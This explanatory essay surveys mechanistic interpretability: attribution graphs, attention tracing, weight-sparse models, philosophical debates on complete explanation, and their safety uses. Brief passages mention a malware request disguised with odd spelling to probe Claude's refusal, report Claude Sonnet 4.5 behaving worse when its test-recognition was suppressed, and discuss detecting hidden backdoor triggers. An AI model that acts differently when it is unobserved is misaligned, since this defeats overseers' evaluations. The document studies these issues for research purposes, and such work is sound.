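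For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of several sports. The other starts at the name and raises the logit of "basketball" while lowering that of "football". Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the answer but much less effect on the other path, as expected if the two run in parallel. This adds to earlier accounts of factual recall by showing how the subject and the question jointly determine the answer. It is still unclear how the model retrieves the sport from the name. Ameisen and colleagues report a complicated set of features at "Jordan", including some that respond to other celebrities and some that respond to unrelated things.

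Error nodes mark what the transcoder failed to reproduce. They send signals to other nodes but receive none, so a path traced back to an error node ends there. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

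Two scores measure how much of a graph the errors account for. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines versions of them for graphs in which a researcher has grouped the features. In the original versions:

- **Completeness** is the share of the connections into nodes that comes from features or input tokens instead of errors. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
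- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the input tokens without reaching an error.

Suppose the output depends on one feature, which depends on a second, which depends on an input token, and errors supply 20% of the signal at each of the three steps. Completeness is 0.80, because every step is 80% explained. Replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Long chains therefore get low replacement scores even when each step is mostly explained.

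This helps explain the results for a prompt that ends "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone":

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Features write to many layers | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Features write to one layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains of features because each feature can write to many layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for training these transcoders, reported a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

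The scored graphs are too large for anyone to read, so researchers prune them. On one prompt, the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while keeping 236 nodes gave 0.87. The paper's simplified diagrams have even fewer parts, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score them because they leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as ones that identify a prompt as a maths problem. The diagrams are therefore less complete than the graphs that were scored.

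A high score also doesn't mean anyone understands the nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph made from all the model's own MLP neurons has a perfect replacement score of 1, since nothing has been replaced. When the researchers kept only 10 to 100 active units, one published family of transcoders scored higher than neurons but another did not. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than their features, so the value of replacing neurons may depend on the model and the type of transcoder.

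In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. It added that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The team that built the method also judged which insights were satisfying, but the estimate is useful because the detailed examples in the two papers come mostly from the successful quarter.

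### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so what it implies about the original model is a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues tested such hypotheses by changing features' contributions inside the original model.

For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit changed but the estimate of the size didn't. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 matches the last digit of 9+9, but suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 you would expect from 6+6.

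The researchers also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A broader test compared how the original model and the local replacement model responded to the same change. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. The differences grew with each further layer, and the replacement model became especially inaccurate about the size of the response.

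Some of the successful tests were easier to pass than they look. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, so they reversed the features' activations or pushed them even further in that direction. Because they kept the attention patterns fixed, a test of a direct connection in the graph was almost certain to succeed. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will reduce B almost by construction, so the effect on C is the informative result.

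### The missing attention step

Holding the attention patterns fixed also removes part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a step backwards from the older account of induction heads. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph indicates that the model answered "B" because of the "B" beside the right option, but it doesn't explain how the model found that option.

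Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this step. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for biases and errors

The features at the current position have activations a_i, and those at the earlier position have activations b_j. The vectors v are the features' directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Researchers can then list the pairs of features that contribute most.

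They also need to know which attention heads are responsible for each connection in the graph. The number of routes through different heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this growth by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one attention layer. But with this method, connections through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt they came from.

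In the "Aunt Sally" example, the method found two steps:

1. At "Sally", heads match features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr". They copy the title, and "Sally" gains a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle.
2. At the second "Aunt", heads look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally".

This mechanism has the same basic structure as the textbook induction circuit, but it partly matches categories instead of identical tokens, so a rule based on exact matches could miss some of what induction heads do. To test it, Kamath and colleagues reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature only where certain heads used it to decide where to attend. Claude stopped answering "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they held the attention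 of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

The multiple-choice result is stronger evidence, because Ameisen and colleagues had already guessed that a "correct answer" feature guides attention but could not check this with their graphs. Kamath and colleagues found heads that used such a feature. When they suppressed the feature on option B and added it to A or C, the model's answer shifted to that option.

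The method still explains attention scores better than it explains attention patterns. Because of the softmax, the attention a position receives depends on the scores of the other positions too, so a full explanation also has to cover why a head didn't attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can list negative contributions but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. They also set aside information about position, which the model would need if the text mentioned several aunts.

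Another option is to replace the attention layers too. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a substitute with thousands of small heads. Only a few are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. The research group OpenMOSS combined these heads with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia now offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from China. "Complete" means that the replacement covers both kinds of layer, not that it reproduces everything they do.

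### The right output from a different computation

Even a replacement with no errors could work differently from the original. Anthropic demonstrated this with a small network that calculates absolute values, in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). The network needs two neurons for each number, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder could learn the same two features. But when one input appeared many times in the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer.

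If the repeated input is (1, −1, 1), the output is (1, 1, 1). The network uses three active neurons, one for each number. The transcoder can instead use a single feature with activation (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)/3, which is 1 for this input, and add that amount to all three outputs. The sparsity penalty favours the single feature. If the input changes to (1, −2, 1), the network outputs (1, 2, 1), but the single feature gives about 1.33 in all three places.

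There is no error node on the repeated input, so the wrong mechanism would get perfect completeness and replacement scores. Only changing the input or intervening can distinguish it from the right one.

Something similar may happen in real graphs. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that write to one layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Transcoders that write to many layers merged these into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model contains this loop, their graph is unfaithful to it.

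### Models trained to have simpler circuits

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a language model that is simple enough to read directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

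The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything else with its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model with the same overall performance. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. Every step is an operation on known weights, so the explanation has no filler terms left.

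Researchers used a circuit for closing nested lists in Python to predict a surprising error. The model must end a list with "]" or "]]". One attention head estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for "]]". If this is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in the original model and in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made the model close a list with too many brackets. These tests used the full model, so they are evidence about more than the isolated circuit.

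However, each explanation covers only one task. The four main components in the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. The six channels in the nesting circuit have 283 such connections, and the description leaves out another 59 components that add 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, so this method is unlikely to produce a competitive model.

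Small circuits can also mislead. Jacob Drori repeated the main result in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), then ran the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, though the model had never learned any such rule. A real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

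In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well on these examples. Many of those circuits relied on this other rule, which the full model wasn't using, so they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model was still right 81% of the time.

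Drori mostly replaced the deleted parts with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, and averaging may give more faithful circuits. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the search method than against training sparse models. They also show why the predictions about long lists matter. A circuit that the search had merely assembled to fit the task would have been unlikely to predict how the full model fails.

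Researchers can also make an existing model sparse. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaces all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 small with products of sparse matrices. After some further training, the sparse version had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for a comparable model trained to be sparse from the start, and it needed less than 1% as much training text. Its circuits were necessary for all four tasks tested. Removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch did almost no harm on two of those tasks, including IOI. But the further training changed GPT-2's weights, so a circuit found in the sparse version still has to be tested on the original model.

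To find out how much of a sparse model people can describe without choosing a task first, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights in the MLP layers. A language model wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "near words for speaking". They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

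recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_model) / (L_removed − L_model)

where L is the loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies, with the weight intact, and with the weight removed everywhere. A good rule has a recovery near 1. Keeping the weight only where the rule does *not* apply should recover almost nothing, and the rule can't cover more than half of the text.

In OpenAI's sparse model, 37% of the sampled nonzero weights passed on the text used to write the rules, but only 15% passed reliably on new text. On new text, 9.6% passed reliably in another sparse model, 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed reliably on new text. Even for these weights, the rule predicts where removing the weight will do damage, but not what the weight contributes to the computation there.

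## How complete does an explanation need to be?

Even in OpenAI's sparse model, most of the sampled weights had no rule that worked reliably on new text. Whether this matters depends on what a complete explanation must include. Philosophers of science have argued about that question for years, and interpretability researchers now disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain.

### Does more detail make an explanation better?

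On the strictest view, a good mechanistic explanation includes every relevant part of the mechanism, what each part does and how the parts are organised, with no gap between one stage and the next. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, finds this standard in the existing philosophical accounts but criticises them for not specifying how to show that an explanation meets it. He suggests building a mathematical model from only the parts and properties in the explanation, then checking whether it produces the behaviour. This is much like testing a circuit's faithfulness, and in both cases an explanation that leaves out redundant parts may still pass.

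Craver denies holding the view that adding detail always improves an explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, although critics took the strict view to mean this. He had already written in 2006 that an ideally complete description would be too unwieldy for prediction and would teach people nothing, because nobody can keep track of so many interactions at once. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, require only that an explanation of how a system works reveal some details of the mechanism. Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, go further and argue that even an ideally complete explanation leaves out details, because it has to identify what produces a general kind of behaviour.

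In a 2013 paper on how mechanisms are organised, Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defend abstraction, arguing that a pattern of connections can explain a behaviour whatever the parts are made of. Suppose gene A switches on gene B, and gene C needs both A and B. A brief signal from A will end before B has built up, so C stays off. The wiring and the delay explain this, and describing the genes' chemistry would add nothing to the explanation.

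An abstract term is therefore not always a filler term. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, discuss a study of Alzheimer's disease that measured how central each brain region was in a network of synchronised activity. Regions that are normally the most central had lost the most centrality in patients, and patients with lower centrality in those regions had poorer cognitive scores. Krickel and colleagues argue that replacing "decrease of centrality" with a list of every patient's exact connections would not improve the explanation. The study is correlational, so the explanation may be wrong, but a longer list of connections wouldn't fix that. "Looks up", in the Louvre example, is a filler term because it stands for a step that nobody can yet describe.

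### Every weight or the algorithm?

A small calculation shows how a list of weights can contain irrelevant detail. One neuron multiplies its input by 3, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by 2. Another neuron uses 6 and 1 instead. Their outputs are always the same:

2 · ReLU(3x) = 1 · ReLU(6x) = 6 · ReLU(x)

The order of the neurons in a layer doesn't matter either, as long as each one keeps its connections. So two networks can have very different lists of weights and still compute the same function.

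But the difference between these two neurons matters for some questions. If damage adds 1 to the first weight of each, their outputs for positive x become 8x and 7x. The individual weights are therefore needed to explain how the network responds to damage, but not how it turns inputs into outputs.

Craver and David Kaplan have a proposal that fits this case, which Krickel and colleagues adopt. They judge completeness relative to a contrast, meaning a question of the form "Why this rather than that?" The relevant details are the ones that make the difference between the two outcomes. For a network that adds 3 and 6 modulo 7, different contrasts need different details:

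| Question | Detail needed |
|---|---|
| Why does the network answer 2 rather than 3? | The waves peak together at 2 |
| Why is its lead smaller for 3 + 6 than for 1 + 1? | It uses the pizza algorithm rather than the clock |
| Why is one logit 17.31 rather than 17.29? | The values of all the weights that affect it |

Naming the algorithm answers the first question at least as well as listing every weight. The weights determine the algorithm, but a bare list leaves the reader to work out which facts matter. An algorithm's name can also be too abstract, as with "it adds with waves," which answers the first question but not the second.

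A statement can explain one fact but not another. In an example from Siegel and Craver, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why it popped. The law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. Similarly, "the model has an induction circuit" may explain why the model repeated an unusual name, but not how the circuit does the copying.

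### The problem of bad parts

Choosing a question doesn't settle how to divide the system into parts. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016), argues that the mechanists' rules don't exclude plainly bad explanations. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. In the textbook explanation, receptors open, sodium enters, and a change in voltage travels along the membrane to the far end, where calcium enters and triggers the release.

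She then constructs three bad explanations of the same neuron. One cites a membrane vibration that always accompanies the signal but does not affect the release. Another divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The third describes every atom in the neuron.

An intervention can show that the vibration is irrelevant, because preventing it would not stop the release. The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. Craver requires good parts to have stable properties, exist under normal conditions, be detectable by several independent methods, and be usable to change other things. Quarter-neurons meet all four requirements. They also pass his test of mutual manipulability, since altering a quarter can alter what the neuron does, and stimulating the neuron alters each quarter. Requiring the *most* stable parts would exclude the quarters, but explanations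 would then have to be given in terms of atoms and the laws of physics, which the mechanists don't want either. Franklin-Hall also rejects the suggestion that good parts are simply the ones scientists accept, because it only describes what scientists do.

Her objection also applies to neural networks. We could divide a 32-layer transformer into four blocks of eight layers and say that each block transforms the residual stream for the next. This description explains almost nothing, even though its "circuit" contains the whole model and is therefore perfectly faithful, with no missing parts. Removing any block would probably ruin the output, so every block also counts as necessary.

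The explanation fails when someone asks why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John". A defender could reply that the second block was in the state that leads to "Mary", but that is like saying a sleeping pill works because of its "dormitive virtue", an old example of an empty explanation that Siegel and Craver repeat. If the defender says instead that the second block records which name appears twice, the account is still a sketch with very large parts, but it predicts what will happen when a researcher patches that block's output, so the experiment could show that it is wrong.

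Requiring testable predictions therefore rules out the worst cases, but it doesn't fully answer Franklin-Hall, because two different ways of dividing a network can both support good predictions. Features from autoencoders of different sizes might be an example. Franklin-Hall concludes that the philosophical account of mechanistic explanation is half finished, not that such explanation is a mistake.

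She also asks why an explanation should stop one level below the behaviour. If opening the black box improves the explanation, opening each part in turn should improve it further. Asking why the network did one thing rather than another partly answers her question, because a researcher can then stop when more detail would no longer change the answer, and start again if the question changes.

### Is the aim realistic for large models?

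In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that mechanistic explanation can work for large models. They compare the models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules.

They doubt that an advanced model can be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If that much compression were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. An explanation that short would also leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

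This argument is convincing against a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against explanations of single behaviours. The wave account of modular addition fits on one page, and a line of code could replace that network, as the argument implies. Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right about stored facts, as Google DeepMind's work on athletes suggests.

The evidence on rare cases is mixed. The IOI circuit failed on some sentences about kisses and necklaces. But the account of how a sparse model closes nested lists predicted an unusual error before anyone had looked for it, so a short explanation can sometimes help researchers find exceptions.

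They also point to the field's record, and say its returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Their examples include saliency maps and the misleading labels for BERT's neurons. Saliency maps highlight parts of an input but don't describe the steps inside the network, so their failures count little against mechanistic explanations in the narrow sense. A better example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers found parts that seemed responsible for one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The study is evidence about both how much work such explanations take and how far they generalise.

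The essay opens with the claim that Google DeepMind had given mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. It later narrows this claim to sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Only the narrower claim is accurate, and it describes a setback for one tool.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. For example, researchers find a pattern associated with honesty and strengthen it to make the model more honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott support this approach partly by pointing out that models often keep their overall behaviour when whole layers are removed. Redundancy could also explain this robustness, and the robustness doesn't show that the layers have no describable function. The patterns also need the same controls as other features.

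The two approaches may also be closer than the essay suggests. A reader named John replied with results from a small Llama model that his team had trained further on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Removing single features had no causal effect for 13 of the 15 features. But three of the five groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature.

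Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in an essay published a month earlier, looking forward to an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. The MRI comparison supports their view on that point.

### Useful results or full circuits?

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks, and now preferred to choose a safety problem and measure progress on a practical proxy task. They also recommended trying simple methods first, such as asking the model or training a probe. On this view, a partial explanation is good enough if it helps with the task more than the simpler methods do.

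One example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was in a test. Researchers suppressed directions associated with this recognition to see whether the model would behave worse, and in some tests it did. They could run this experiment without knowing how the model recognises a test. But if some of its recognition depended on other directions, the experiment could have understated how much worse the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

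In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on sparse models, defended the older aim of fully understanding how networks work. He argues that someone who knows the cause of a fault can better judge whether a repair will hold in new situations. He also argues that researchers can measure progress toward this aim by tracking whether circuits are becoming smaller and more faithful.

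Both measures can mislead. An intervention can succeed at a practical task even if it rests on a mistaken explanation, which is a risk when researchers edit facts in a model. A small, accurate circuit can use a rule that the full model doesn't use, as in Drori's experiments. Gao's argument is strongest where no good practical test exists. For example, nobody can directly measure success at finding a dangerous behaviour that has never appeared. Where a test does exist, Nanda and colleagues have the better argument, because the work needed for a full account is hard to justify if it helps no more than a probe on that test.

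### Limits from complexity theory

Finding a complete circuit might also take too much computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, 2024) studies this for multilayer perceptrons. One problem it covers is finding the smallest set of neurons that gives the network's answer when run without the other neurons.

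A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible sets of neurons, which is too many to check when the network is large. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard even for a single input. A method that found it quickly in every case would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution, so there is probably no such method. Requiring the circuit to work on every input makes the problem harder still. Many versions remain hard even if the researcher accepts an approximate answer.

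Some weaker goals are achievable. Adolfi and colleagues show that a fast method can find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works but contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. One way to do this for a single input is to put the neurons in any order and remove them from the front. The network works with none removed and fails with all of them removed, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 14 tests for 10,000 neurons. The guarantee is weak because most of the remaining neurons may still be unnecessary.

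These worst-case proofs show that some networks are hard to analyse, but those networks may look nothing like the ones training produces. Route planning for delivery vans is also NP-hard, yet companies routinely find good routes. Training might produce regular structure that makes circuits easier to find, but we can only find out by experimenting on trained networks. Worst cases matter more if someone has deliberately chosen the weights to hide something.

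A researcher with a good hypothesis can also avoid the search, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition. Testing whether a proposed circuit works on one input takes a single run, but proving that it works on all inputs can again be very hard.

### Three uses, three standards

A summary of a model's past behaviour can be enough to predict what it will do on familiar inputs, without any account of the mechanism, as long as nothing important changes. Craver illustrates the risk of relying on such a summary with an experiment by Daniel Povinelli. Chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in the bottom. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut, which avoided the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over so that the trap no longer worked, they kept following the same rule. An account of the mechanism becomes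 more valuable when new inputs differ from the old ones in ways that affect how the mechanism works.

To repair a fault, a researcher needs a causal explanation of only the parts that can produce it, including any backups. The explanation must also cover what else those parts do, because disabling an attention head that produces an unwanted answer will cause a new fault if the head also helps with grammar. The researcher doesn't need to know how the head computes its output, provided the repair works on new inputs and doesn't change other behaviours.

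Ruling out a hidden cause of bad behaviour is much harder, because the claim is about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a model behaves badly on one prompt in 100,000, and a proposed circuit matches it on all the others. The circuit agrees with the model 99.999% of the time. The chance that 10,000 random prompts include even one bad case is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Raising this to 95% would take about 300,000 prompts, and far more if the trigger were a particular sentence nobody would write by accident. Replacing the activity of the rest of the model with its average doesn't help either, because the average comes from ordinary prompts, on which the hidden cause is inactive.

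A developer who wants to rule out such a cause therefore has to study the remainder directly. They can search for inputs on which the left-out parts change the output, or prove a limit on how much those parts could change it. Wu and colleagues proved such a limit for small networks, but nobody has done this for a large language model. Researchers can also train hidden triggers into copies of the model and check whether their method finds them. If it misses them, its failure to find a trigger in the original is poor evidence that there is none. Finding the planted triggers makes that evidence better, but mainly for triggers that resemble them.
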